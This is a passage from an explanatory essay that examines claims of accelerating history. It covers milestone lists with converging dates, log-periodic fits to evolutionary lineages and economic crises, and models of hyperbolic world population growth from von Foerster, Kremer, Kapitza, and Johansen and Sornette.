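A chain of crises need not accelerate. Each way of life will be shorter than the last only if its members exhaust its possibilities faster each time, which is plausible if their numbers and power grow with every leap. For the acceleration ratio to be constant, the speed of exhaustion must also rise by the same factor every time, and the crisis theory does not determine that factor.

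Francis Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, proposed a mechanism that works without crises. Termites build by leaving mud that other termites add to, and biologists call this coordination through traces stigmergy. Heylighen argues that people do the same with tools, books and software. Each solution stays in the shared environment, where others find and improve it, so every advance makes the next one easier.

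If the speed of invention is merely proportional to the stock of solutions, the stock grows exponentially and there is no convergence date. Heylighen's theory adds ephemeralization, a term he took from the designer Buckminster Fuller for doing ever more with less time, energy and material. Ideas then also travel faster as the stock grows, so the growth rate rises, which could produce a singularity. Whether it does depends on how strongly the growth rate responds to the stock. The theory doesn't specify this, just as the crisis theory doesn't specify its factor. Writers who want a number for the acceleration ratio have taken it from milestone lists.

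### Panov's list and Modis's list

Graeme Snooks, an Australian economist, was among the first to describe such a ratio. Beginning with *The Dynamic Society* (1996), Snooks presented the history of life as a series of great waves, each roughly a third as long as the one before. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, notes that Snooks never tried to calculate a convergence date. Panov calculated one using 20 events. The table below uses the midpoint where Panov gives a range of dates. The last column divides each interval by the next one, so a perfect spiral would have the same number in every row.

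| No. | Leap | Date | Years to next leap | Ratio to next interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 2.5 billion | 2.6 |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion | 950 million | 3.0 |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 550 million | 315 million | 1.9 |
| 3 | Reptiles dominant on land | 235 million | 169 million | 3.9 |
| 4 | Mammals dominant on land | 66 million | 43.5 million | 2.4 |
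| 5 | Many kinds of ape | 22.5 million | 18.1 million | 7.0 |
| 6 | First hominids | 4.4 million | 2.6 million | 2.3 |
| 7 | First stone tools | 1.8 million | 1.15 million | 4.6 |
| 8 | Fire | 650,000 | 250,000 | 0.9 |
| 9 | Standardised stone tools | 400,000 | 275,000 | 3.2 |
| 10 | Neanderthal culture, burials | 125,000 | 85,000 | 2.9 |
| 11 | Modern humans, widespread art | 40,000 | 29,500 | 5.9 |
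| 12 | Farming | 10,500 | 5,000 | 1.8 |
| 13 | Cities, states and writing | 3500 BC | 2,850 | 2.4 |
| 14 | Iron Age empires, new philosophies | 650 BC | 1,160 | 1.2 |
| 15 | Start of the Middle Ages | AD 515 | 985 | 2.9 |
| 16 | Printing and manufacture | 1500 | 335 | 2.9 |
| 17 | Steam, electricity and telegraph | 1835 | 115 | 2.8 |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | 41 | |
| 19 | Collapse of the communist bloc | 1991 | | |

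The average ratio is 2.7, close to the 2.67 that Panov obtained by fitting the whole series. The trend is strong, but individual ratios range from 0.9 to 7.0, and one interval is longer than the one before it. Panov's fit converged on 2004, which has passed.

Theodore Modis, a physicist who works on forecasting, compiled a separate list of 27 milestones in 2002. It starts with the Milky Way, 10 billion years ago, and ends with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which Modis dates to 1995. Many entries average the dates of several events, so the first primates and the extinction of the dinosaurs share a date of 54.6 million years ago, which is right for neither. On average, each interval between milestones is 2.1 times as long as the next.

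Modis treated all the milestones as equally important, and defined importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity each milestone adds is then inversely proportional to that time, so Modis's measure of complexity amounts to the rate at which milestones occur. Ray Kurzweil reused the list in *The Singularity Is Near* for a version of his chart "Countdown to Singularity", which plots the time to the next event against the time before the present.

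Korotayev compared the references behind the two lists and found that Modis and Panov had no source in common. Modis used works in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 sources were by Russian scientists writing in Russian. Only the origin of life has the same name and date in both lists. Both also include 1950, which Panov calls the information revolution and Modis associates with DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy and the Cold War. Modis has ten milestones between 400 million and 150,000 years ago and Panov has seven, but few of them match.

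### Korotayev's curve

Korotayev was at first sceptical of both lists, and he still has complaints about their dates and selections. He changed his mind about the pattern after fitting the same kind of curve to each. He plotted the rate of leaps against the time left until a trial convergence date, and looked for the date and the curve that fitted best. With the exponents rounded to 1, the results are:

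| List | Rate of leaps per year | R² | α implied by the constant | Average α in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | 2.054/(2029 − t) | 0.9989 | 1.95 | 2.1 |
| Panov | 1.886/(2027 − t) | 0.9991 | 2.13 | 2.7 |

R² is the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, so 1 would be a perfect fit. The implied ratios come from α = C/(C − 1). For Panov's list, the implied ratio of 2.13 is well below his own 2.67, mostly because the exponent was rounded. With the unrounded exponent of 1.01, the implied ratio falls from about 2.9 at the origin of life to 2.2 in 1950, a range that includes Panov's figure.

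These fits are hyperbolic, and an exponential can't approximate them. In Modis's list, the rate rises from one leap in 6 billion years to one in 45 years. That is an increase of 130 million times, or 27 doublings, in 10 billion years. If the growth were exponential, the doublings would be evenly spaced, one every 370 million years. The rate would have risen by about 0.002% since the invention of farming, whereas in the list it rose 135-fold. Kurzweil's description of the acceleration as exponential therefore does not fit the list he used.

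Even with an R² of 0.999, the fitted curve can miss single intervals by a wide margin, because the rates span nearly eight powers of ten. After Panov's leap number 8, for instance, the curve gives a wait of about 390,000 years, while the list gives 250,000.

The similarity of the two constants is also of limited significance, because it shows only that the two authors divided history about equally finely. The near agreement on the date is more interesting, but that date depends heavily on the last interval. Panov's last interval is 41 years, which gives 1950 + 41 × 1.886 = 2027, exactly the fitted date. If his last event had been the dot-com crash of 2000 instead of the end of the communist bloc, the same calculation would give 2044. Korotayev interprets the date as the point around which acceleration turns into slowdown.

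Korotayev also uses the curve to describe the growth of complexity, counted as the number of leaps so far. Adding up the rate over time gives

n = A − C·ln(t* − t)

with A a constant. With C = 1.886, this yields more than 33 leaps between the origin of life and 1950, but Panov lists 18. The mistake is in using the average rate over each wait as if it were the rate at the start. With the constant for the rate at a given instant, which is 1.02 for Panov's α, the formula gives 18 leaps.

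Alexey Fomin's 2018 calculations, reported by Korotayev, may explain the constant ratio. Fomin estimated that world population multiplied by about 2.8 between successive leaps in the human part of Panov's list. Under hyperbolic growth, the time each multiplication takes shrinks by the same factor. Fomin put both the population factor and the acceleration ratio between 2.5 and 2.8. This would explain the ratio if each leap requires the population to grow by a fixed factor, as it might if more people produce more inventions. It can't explain the part of the list before humans existed, which is more than 99.9% of the time covered.

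### A tree whose branches get shorter

The palaeontologist Jean Chaline, the astrophysicist Laurent Nottale and the economist Pierre Grou arrived at a converging series from a different starting point. In *L'arbre de la vie a-t-il une structure fractale ?* (1999), they asked whether the tree of life is a fractal, a shape that repeats itself at smaller scales. In an ordinary tree, for example, small branches look like scaled-down copies of large ones.

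Their derivation starts at a fork where a branch of radius r divides into k smaller ones of radius r′. If the total cross-section stays the same, as it would if the same sap flowed through both levels, then k·r′² = r². They allow for other kinds of tree by replacing the 2 with a general exponent D, the fractal dimension. The radius then shrinks by a factor k^(1/D) at every fork. If the tree is a true copy of itself at each scale, branch lengths shrink by the same factor, which they call g:

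g = k^(1/D)

The lengths from the trunk to the tips add up to L₀·g/(g − 1), where L₀ is the length of the trunk. In a tree of life, length stands for time, so each branch is the wait between two evolutionary leaps, and the waits along any one lineage add up to a finite total. The leaps therefore fall at

T_n = T_c + (T₀ − T_c)·g^(−n)

This is Panov's formula with different letters. T_c is the convergence date t*, and g is the acceleration ratio α.

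They then fitted the formula to dated events in five lineages. Dates are in millions of years (My).

| Lineage | Leaps | Period covered | α | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life in general, up to the first primates | 8 | 3,500–65 My ago | 1.81 ± 0.07 | About 15 My ago |
| Sauropod dinosaurs | 5 | 230–157 My ago | 1.5 ± 0.1 | 139 My ago |
| North American horses | 9 | 54–6 My ago | 1.30 ± 0.05 | 0.4 ± 4 My ahead |
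| Primates | 7 | 65–0.18 My ago | 1.74 ± 0.01 | 2.25 ± 0.8 My ahead |
| Rodents | 7 | 50–2 My ago | 1.28 | 12 ± 6 My ahead |

Nottale (2008), in *Scale relativity and fractal space-time*, adds two groups, the theropod dinosaurs and the echinoderms (which include starfish and sea urchins), for a total of seven. The theropods' evolutionary leaps come ever faster, like those of the earlier five groups.

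Chaline and his co-authors interpret a convergence date as the end of a lineage's capacity to produce new forms, not as a moment when anything becomes infinite. The sauropods fit that reading best, since no new major group of them appears after about 156 million years ago, although they survived for another 90 million years. North American horses died out 10,000 years ago, close to their convergence date, but that date has an error of four million years either way, which makes a match easy to get.

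Several of the ratios are near 1.73, the square root of 3, and others are near 1.32, the square root of 1.73. Counting twice as many events in a lineage changes its ratio from the first value to the second. Chaline and colleagues suggest that an average fork has three surviving branches (k = 3) and that D is 2 because life spreads over a surface. But they inferred the three branches from the ratio instead of counting them. Biologists usually resolve evolutionary trees into two-way forks, which would give a ratio of 1.41 with D = 2.

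### Lineages that slow down

Echinoderms show the opposite pattern to the other six, with leaps that come at lengthening intervals, according to *Fractal structure of evolutionary trees* (2002). Their convergence date comes before the leaps, close to their first appearance around the start of the Cambrian period, so their spiral unwinds outwards. The first steps of rodent evolution also slow down, before the later acceleration. *Continu versus discontinu linéaire versus non linéaire dans l'évolution des espèces* compares acceleration and deceleration to earthquakes, in which shocks come faster before the main event and aftershocks come more slowly following it.

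The group has also applied the slowing version outside evolution. Cash, Chaline and colleagues (2002), in *Développement humain et loi log-périodique*, dated 17 stages of human growth, from the embryo's first division at 30 hours to adulthood. Each interval is about 1.71 times as long as the one before, and the fitted starting point is within a few hours of conception. Extended past adulthood, the series gives further stages at ages 30–35, 52–57 and shortly before 100. Brissaud, Chaline and colleagues (2012), in *Expansions territoriales log-périodiques*, fitted the growth of Russia to three waves of conquest centred on 1472, 1607 and 1858, and again got a ratio of 1.71. Since any three dates give some ratio between their two intervals, the real test was a fourth wave, which the formula put at 1400. The territorial record suggested about 1388.

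Brissaud and colleagues claim that ratios from all these fields cluster around 1.316, 1.732 and 2.280, which are successive powers of the fourth root of 3. The claim is hard to disprove because any ratio between 1.15 and 2.6 is within 15% of one of these values. The first sauropod estimate, 1.5, is about halfway between the first two.

### How they tested the fit

To test a series, Chaline's group numbers the events in order and picks a trial convergence date. If the law holds for that date, the logarithm of the time left falls on a straight line when plotted against the event's number. They measure how well the points fit a line with Student's t, which rises as the fit improves. They repeat this for many trial dates and take the one with the highest t as their estimate of t*. The slope of its line gives α.

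The usual tables for t don't work here. Events in chronological order always make a sloping line, even when the dates are random, and the choice of the best convergence date straightens it further. So they drew random dates, sorted them, and put them through the same procedure to see how high t goes by chance. Cash and colleagues give the thresholds:

| Number of events | 5 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
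| t that chance reaches 1 time in 100 | 34 | 27 | 26 | 32 | 40 |
| t that chance reaches 1 time in 1,000 | 100 | 46 | 37 | 44 | 52 |

An ordinary test with seven points needs a t of only about 7 to reach the one-in-a-thousand level, so this correction is large and necessary. With seven points, a t of 27 corresponds to an R² of 0.993. Sorted random dates can therefore appear to fit very well, which is another reason not to rely on R² alone, although Korotayev's regression uses different variables.

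Most of the real series exceed the thresholds. The primates score 71, life in general 52, rodents 46 and horses 40. The sauropods score 70, which falls between the two levels for a series of only five events. So the dates aren't scattered evenly over time. This is a modest result, because other accelerating patterns would also score higher than evenly scattered dates. *Discrete scale invariance and complex dimensions*, a review of log-periodic patterns, warns that the result is meaningful only if the events were chosen independently of the law.

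There is some reason to worry about that. The group found no acceleration when they used all the dinosaur dates in a standard guide. It appeared only when they used just the main forks of one published sauropod tree. They justify this by saying that the full set mixes large and small branches. For the horses, they merged the first three genera into a single event and assumed that three events between 6 and 2 million years ago are missing from the record. For the rodents, two reasonable ways of identifying the peaks gave convergence dates 12 and 35 million years in the future.

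The primate series shows how much the convergence date can change when events are added. Chaline's list has no leap between the first members of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, and modern humans, 180,000 years ago, but Panov's has two, at 650,000 and 400,000 years ago. Adding these to the primate series and repeating the fit moves the convergence date from 2.25 million years in the future to within about 100,000 years of the present. The t value drops to about 33, which still passes the one-in-a-hundred threshold for nine events. Nottale expects t* not to depend on how many events are included. That holds when the extra events are spread evenly through the series, but these two are not.

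Critics could also object that the whole pattern is an effect of perspective. Old fossils are rarer and their dates less certain, so palaeontologists record fewer events the further back they look. Chaline and colleagues reply that such an illusion would always converge on the present, whereas the sauropod dates converge on 139 million years ago. This is a good argument for the sauropods, but it doesn't rule out an illusion for the horses or life in general, whose convergence dates are indistinguishable from the present within the margin of error.

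### The crises of Western civilisation

The group's fit for Western civilisation as a whole builds on the work of Grou, who had described the economy since the Neolithic as a succession of dominant centres, each ending in crisis. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* lists the 14 dates:

| Centre | Date of crisis |
|---|---|
| Neolithic | 6500 BC |
| Egypt | 3000 BC, 900 BC |
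| Greece | 100 BC |
| Rome | AD 400 |
| Byzantium | 800 |
| Arab expansion | 1100 |
| Southern Europe | 1400 |
| Netherlands | 1650 |
| Great Britain | 1775, 1830, 1880, 1935 |
| United States | 1975 |

The published fit has an acceleration ratio of 1.32 ± 0.018 and a convergence date of 2080 ± 30. Its t value is 145, far above the one-in-a-thousand significance level, which is about 50 for 14 events.

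Numbering the 14 dates consecutively gives a ratio of about 1.4, a convergence date in the early 2040s and a t of about 50, which don't match the published figures. Leaving three numbers empty, as though crises were missing between 6500 and 3000 BC, between 3000 and 900 BC, and between 1400 and 1650, reproduces the published ratio, with a t of about 130 for a convergence date of 2080. The horse series was treated the same way. Missing crises are quite possible in the poorly recorded early millennia, but less so between 1400 and 1650. Being free to insert gaps makes any series fit better, even a random one, so the estimated probability of a chance fit has to account for it. Without the gaps, the acceleration is still significant, at roughly one in a thousand, but the convergence date is about 40 years earlier.

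The formula can also be used to forecast crises. The 1996 forecast put the next crisis in 1997–2000, and Nottale counts the market crashes of 1998 and 2000 as a success. The two after that were expected in 2015–2020 and 2030–2035. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s came in 2008, midway between the first two predicted periods. The 2020 recession came at the end of the second period, but the COVID-19 pandemic caused it.

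Nottale also fitted an accelerating law of the same family, without the log-periodic steps, to the shrinking summer ice of the Arctic. He obtained a convergence date of 2012, with the sea free of ice by September 2011. The curve fitted the data up to 2008 far better than a steady decline did. Vidal (2009), in *The Evolution and Development of the Universe*, records that Nottale then moved the date to 2014–2015. The ice hasn't disappeared; its record minimum, in 2012, was about 3.4 million square kilometres, and the summer minimum stayed above that level over the next decade.

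## The continuous view: population growth and the date 13 November 2026

A milestone list depends on its author's judgement about which events count as leaps, but world population is a single quantity that historians have estimated for many dates. A curve fitted to those estimates gives a convergence date without requiring that judgement. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the best-known curve of this kind in *Doomsday* (*Science*, 1960) and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026.

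### An equation for creatures that cooperate

Heinz von Foerster and his two co-authors worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They started from the equation for exponential growth, d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, where *N* is the population and *a* is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually assume that *a* decreases as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and this gives the S-curve. Fruit fly populations in milk bottles follow this curve well.

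The three engineers argued that the S-curve suits creatures that can't communicate. People can form coalitions, and if everyone joined the same one, humanity would be a single player in a game against nature. A larger coalition may be a better one, so they let a rise with N:

a = a₀·N^(1/k)

The solution is

N = K/(t* − t)^k

This is the general equation for faster-than-exponential growth, with δ = 1/k, and k = 1 gives an exact hyperbola.

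They searched the literature for estimates of world population and threw out those that seemed to copy one another. That left 24, from the time of Christ to 1958. A least-squares fit gave:

- t* = 2026.87 ± 5.50
- K = 179 billion ± 14 billion
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until 2026.87. The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by 7%. The date 2026.87 falls on 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday. The date had an error of five and a half years either way, so naming the day was a joke. TIME reported in 1960 that von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population and wanted to draw attention to where accelerating growth leads.

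They also suggested that, using the same formula, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They estimated their own error at about 10 years. Each error is between a seventh and a quarter of the time then remaining. Such a curve therefore gives a date accurate to a few years only when the date is a few decades away.

Extrapolating backwards is riskier. The formula gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is reasonable, but it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age astronomers then estimated for the universe.

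### The replies and the outcome

According to Stuart Umpleby's list in *Papers on World Population*, *Science* printed two batches of letters in response in 1961, and the three authors replied in 1962 under the title "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies". Demographers use "projection" for what follows if stated assumptions hold, and "forecast" for what they expect to happen. The 1960 paper had offered both. Its subtitle made the result conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia, but the text also stated that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years".

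According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), critics objected that the equation took too little account of how fast a human population can grow. The objection is serious because in 2002 the formula's growth rate, 0.99 divided by the years left, passes 4% a year, about the fastest growth on record for a modern country. From May 2025 the population would have to double in less time than a pregnancy lasts.

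Later checks nevertheless favoured the formula for a long time. The mathematician James Serrin published "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975, and Umpleby followed in 1987 with "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula with population estimates in billions, taken from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) up to 1960 and from the United Nations after that.

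| Year | Formula | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1999 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| Nov 2022 | 45 | 8.0 |
| 13 Nov 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The first rows show how much the 7% fit depends on which 24 estimates von Foerster and his colleagues used. For the year 1, the formula gives a population more than 40% below the estimates here. Nobody knows ancient population sizes well enough to say which is right.

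Willms points out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of the predicted path at the halfway point, 1994. IBTimes UK reports that growth fell behind that path from about 1993. These statements are compatible because population can be ahead of a curve while growing too slowly to stay there. Population grew by 2.0% a year in the 1960s, when the formula required only 1.6%, but by 1.8% a year in the 1980s, when the formula required 2.4%. So in 1987 population was still about 300 million ahead of schedule, but its lead had been shrinking for roughly a decade. The lead ran out around 1995, and population then fell behind very quickly.

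Von Foerster and his co-authors proposed stopping the curve with a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. IBTimes UK reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly under half what it was then. Most of the fall came from parents' own choices, although China imposed limits by law. Population is still growing because death rates have fallen too.

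### From people to ideas to more people

The coalition argument gives no reason why the growth rate should rise in proportion to N rather than, say, its square root. The economist Michael Kremer gave a reason based on two assumptions.

The first comes from Malthus. Output per head is y = A/N^s, where A is the level of technology, N is population, and s is land's share of output, perhaps a third. Population grows until y falls to the level at which births equal deaths. Technology then determines population, and if s is a third, a 1% improvement in A raises N by 1/s percent, or about 3%.

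The second is that an idea costs the same to invent however many people use it. If each person has the same small chance g of inventing something useful, twice as many people produce twice as many ideas, and all of them can use every one. The growth rate of A is then g·N. Putting the two together,

growth rate of N = (g/s)·N

which is the hyperbola, with C = s/g. The number that matters is the number of people whose ideas can reach a place, not the number who live there. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is richer than the more populous Zaire because it can use inventions made elsewhere.

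Kremer tested this on population estimates from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods. The annual growth rate was 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin. Inverting the slope gives a C of 191 billion, close to von Foerster's 179 billion.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both used many of the same historical guesses. The straight line accounts for 92% of the variation only when every period counts equally, regardless of length, which lets the last few decades dominate. When Kremer gave more weight to long periods, the figure fell to 62%, though the slope hardly changed. In the unweighted data, the relationship disappears in some stretches, including the centuries after the Roman Empire began to decline and the centuries of the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

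The second test compares places instead of dates. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and one another. If all began with similar technology and population density, the larger landmasses had more inventors and should have been further ahead when contact resumed around 1500. The last column gives the density that Kremer's equation implies once it is set to match the Old World.

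| Region | Area (million km²) | People per km², 1500 | Density from the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by design) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.007 | 0 | not given |

Technology followed the same order. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and fire-making, and had lost their ancestors' bone tools. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that chance would put the four inhabited regions in this order one time in 24, or one in 120 with Flinders Island included.

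Those odds assume that nothing else that helps technology varies with land area, but a bigger landmass has more plants and animals to domesticate. The quantities fit less well than the ranking. The equation gives the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density, and to match the Old World it needs an effect of population on growth more than six times as strong as the one in Kremer's time series. Kremer acknowledges both discrepancies. The test is still good evidence that isolated small populations fell behind, but it is much weaker evidence for the exact proportionality that makes growth hyperbolic.

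### How falling birth rates broke the loop

In the simple model people never get richer, because population catches up with every invention at once. Kremer then limited how fast population can catch up. As the population grows, inventions come faster, until people can't multiply quickly enough to use up the gains and income per head starts to rise.

At low incomes more food means more surviving children. Above a certain income, further growth in income lowers the birth rate, for reasons that economists have studied separately: time spent on children costs more in lost wages, parents invest in schooling for fewer children, and women's wages rise relative to men's. For a million years new ideas had led to more people, who produced more ideas. Past the turning point, new ideas lead to slower population growth, even without any shortage of food or space.

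This explanation fits the order of events. Population growth peaked at about 2.1% a year around 1970, according to *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, 2001). It then fell while incomes were rising.

Technology may or may not go on accelerating after population stops. Kremer used a more general equation for ideas, due to the economist Charles Jones:

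dA/dt = g·N^ψ·A^φ

A constant population produces a constant growth rate of technology if φ is 1, and ever slower growth if φ is below 1, because each idea then makes the next proportional gain harder. Kremer estimated φ at 2/5 and ψ at 6/5 by combining the historical record with modern growth of 2% a year in productivity and 1% in population. With those values, technology grows twice as fast as the population in the long run, so its growth eventually slows if the population stops growing. The estimates are rough and assume that the supply of ideas depends on the number of people.

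### Kapitza's rounded peak

Kremer derived the slowdown from choices about children. The physicist Sergei Kapitza, whose eleven shrinking epochs of history came up among the cyclical models, built it into the curve instead. Under hyperbolic growth the number of people added each year is C/x², where x is the time left until t*. Kapitza (1992), in *A mathematical model for global population growth*, treated the growth of humanity as an explosion that stabilises, and the later form of the equation is

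dN/dt = C/(x² + τ²)

The new constant τ is a length of time, which Kapitza connected with the human lifespan. While x is several times larger than τ, the added term makes almost no difference. When x equals τ, growth is half what the hyperbola would give, and at x = 0 it reaches a finite maximum of C/τ². After that the yearly increase declines along the mirror image of its rise. The population is

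N = (C/τ)·arccot(x/τ)

and it levels off at πC/τ.

Kapitza's preferred fit had C = 186 billion, τ = 42 years and t* = 2007, which gives a ceiling of 14 billion. The 1992 version gave a ceiling of 15 billion, and Kapitza's 1999 book on the growth of humanity gives 12 to 13 billion. Including τ made the convergence date about twenty years earlier than von Foerster's and changed its meaning. In this equation, t* is the year when the population grows by the most people and reaches half its ceiling.

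For 2026 the fit gives 8.8 billion people, half a billion too many, which is a good result for a curve from the 1990s. It is less accurate on timing, since its percentage growth rate peaks at 1.7% in 1989, about two decades after the actual peak and well below it. The same error makes the fit's population ceiling higher than the world is likely to reach.

Kapitza argued that the slowdown comes from the internal workings of the human system, in which people interact by exchanging information, and owes little to a shortage of resources. Kremer agrees about resources. But Kapitza's equation does not include births, and he obtained τ = 42 years by fitting a curve to a transition that had already begun. The closeness of τ to a human time scale is therefore at best a hint about the cause.

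Kapitza also used τ to correct the model for the distant past. He added a minimum growth of one person per τ years, which moves the starting point from von Foerster's date of 200 billion years ago to 4.4 million years ago, near the time when the human line separated from those of the apes.

### Equal multiplications, shrinking intervals

The curves so far are smooth, while the spiral view describes leaps. Alexey Fomin connected the two by showing that, on a hyperbola, each multiplication of the population by a factor p takes 1/p as long as the one before, so leaps spaced by equal multiplications converge with α = p. The 1960 paper gives the same relation for any exponent k, with intervals that shrink by a factor of p^(1/k).

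A smooth hyperbola has no special ratio. One can divide it into doublings, which gives α = 2, or into multiplications by 2.8, which gives α = 2.8. Choosing a particular ratio requires a further assumption, such as that a new way of life needs 2.8 times as many people as the old one, and that assumption needs its own evidence.

World population can be used to check whether the intervals are still shrinking. It reached 1 billion in 1804, 2 billion in 1927, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. The doublings took 123, 47 and 48 years. Under von Foerster's formula, the last doubling would have taken about 23 years.

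### Johansen and Sornette's fit

Even if the hyperbola has no preferred ratio, regular swings around it could reveal one. Johansen and Sornette had already used such swings to study stock-market crashes, and they looked for them in United Nations estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1998. They also examined world output and several stock-market indices, including the Dow Jones from 1790.

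They first fixed t* at 2030, 2040 and 2050 in turn and plotted log population against log time left. All three gave a fair straight line, because a later date improved the fit for recent decades and worsened it for early centuries. When they let the computer choose, the plain power law converged on 2078, with population growing as x^(−1.9), a steeper curve than von Foerster's. With so few points the date was poorly determined, so they added an oscillation:

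N = A + B·x^β + D·x^β·cos(ω·ln x + φ)

The cosine depends on the logarithm of the time left, so its peaks get closer together as t* approaches. The best fit had t* = 2056, β = −1.4 and ω = 6.3, with swings of 5% to 10% around the trend. Another fit, almost as good, had t* = 2079.

To test how much the result depended on single data points, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, leaving out up to three estimates at either end or adding the figure of 6 billion expected for October 1999. Seven versions gave similar results, which they summarised as a date of 2052 ± 10 and a ratio between successive swings of 2.8 ± 0.3. The eighth, which stopped in 1970, around the time of fastest growth, gave a different date.

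The formula with the oscillation has about a quarter of the plain formula's error, which Johansen and Sornette took as strong support. But it has seven adjustable constants to the plain formula's four, and the data set is small. They argued that A, B and D shouldn't count as free because the computer calculates them once the others are fixed, but constants calculated that way are still fitted to the data. The data also cover only about three and a half swings, as the time left before the singularity falls from 2,056 years in the year 0 to 58 in 1998. The first swing rests on three estimates, for the years 0, 1000 and 1250.

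The Dow Jones seemed to confirm the result, with t* = 2053 and ω = 6.5. The agreement is partly due to how the fits were selected. Johansen and Sornette discarded most of the solutions because their constants fell outside ranges taken from earlier work on crashes, and the permitted range for ω, 4.5 to 9, limits the ratio to between 2 and 4. On their curve, the index reached 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020. The actual index ended 2020 near 30,600 and first closed above 40,000 in 2024.

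Why should population and markets share a date at all? Johansen and Sornette offered an answer that doesn't depend on the fits. Suppose technology A grows with capital K as well as with itself, and capital grows out of output:

dA/dt = b·A^θ·K^β

Technology alone reaches a singularity only if θ is above 1. When capital grows alongside it, they show that θ + β above 1 is enough, even with a constant population. With θ = 0.8 and β = 0.4, for example, the two feedbacks together produce a singularity that neither would produce alone. Variables coupled in this way blow up at the same moment.

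### A change of regime

Johansen and Sornette knew in 2001 that growth had been slowing for thirty years. They read the convergence date as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, because real systems never reach infinity. They compared this to a coin spinning down on a table, which rattles faster and faster towards an infinite frequency until friction stops it. Population growth peaked in 1970, about 80 years before t*. That gap is only 4% of the period their data cover, so they concluded that the world had already entered the transition. They thought it could lead to several outcomes, including a severe recession, a balanced economy built on knowledge, and a new round of acceleration if people colonise other planets.

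The slowdown was certainly a change of regime in population history, but it gives little support to the date of 2052. Between 1998 and 2026 the smooth part of their best fit multiplies the population by 2.5, while the real population grew by a factor of 1.4. If a population that follows the curve confirms the singularity and one that leaves it confirms the transition, no population figure could have been evidence against 2052. Kapitza's equation is easier to refute because it gives a definite figure for every year before and after the peak.

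### The spiral inside a complex power

The oscillating formula has a compact origin that leads back to the logarithmic spiral. Johansen and Sornette obtained it by letting the exponent of a power law be a complex number, β + iω, where i is the square root of −1. Since x is e^(ln x),

x^(β + iω) = x^β·e^(iω·ln x) = x^β·[cos(ω·ln x) + i·sin(ω·ln x)]

A complex number is a point on a plane, with its real part measured along one axis and its imaginary part along the other. This point lies at a distance r = x^β from the centre, at an angle θ = ω·ln x. Eliminating x gives

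r = e^((β/ω)·θ)

which is a logarithmic spiral with b = β/ω. The real part, x^β·cos(ω·ln x), is the spiral's shadow on the horizontal axis. As the point goes round, the shadow swings back and forth, and this is the log-periodic oscillation.

The point completes a turn when ω·ln x changes by 2π, so each turn divides the time left by e^(2π/ω), or 2.71 when ω = 6.3. For illustration, the following turns start 1,000 years before a t* of 2056, with an initial radius of 1.

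| Turn | Years left | Date | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1056 | 1 |
| 1 | 369 | 1687 | 4 |
| 2 | 136 | 1920 | 16 |
| 3 | 50 | 2006 | 66 |
| 4 | 19 | 2037 | 266 |

This spiral winds outwards because β is negative, so population grows as the date approaches. The spiral of leaps wound inwards because its radius was the time left, which corresponds to β = 1 in the same formula. Panov's α of 2.67 corresponds to ω = 6.4, almost the value that Johansen and Sornette found in population. Their margin of error for the ratio, 2.5 to 3.1, is wide enough to make such a match fairly likely, and the evidence for any ratio in the population data comes from those three and a half swings.

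### Growth feedback and a restoring force

A complex exponent describes a spiral without explaining what would make a population follow one. Sornette and Ide (2001), in *Theory of self-similar oscillatory finite-time singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, proposed a mechanism with two competing effects. Let σ be the growth rate of the population and z = ln(N/K) its distance, on a logarithmic scale, from a fixed carrying capacity K. Then

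dz/dt = σ

dσ/dt = σ·|σ|^(m−1) − γ·z·|z|^(n−1)

The first term makes the growth rate rise faster the higher it already is. An ordinary hyperbola is the case m = 2, because there σ = 1/x and its speed of change is 1/x², or σ². The second term pulls the population back towards K, with a strength set by γ. Because this pull acts on the growth rate rather than directly on the population, the population is still growing when it reaches K. It overshoots, slows, shrinks, and overshoots in the other direction, like a pendulum.

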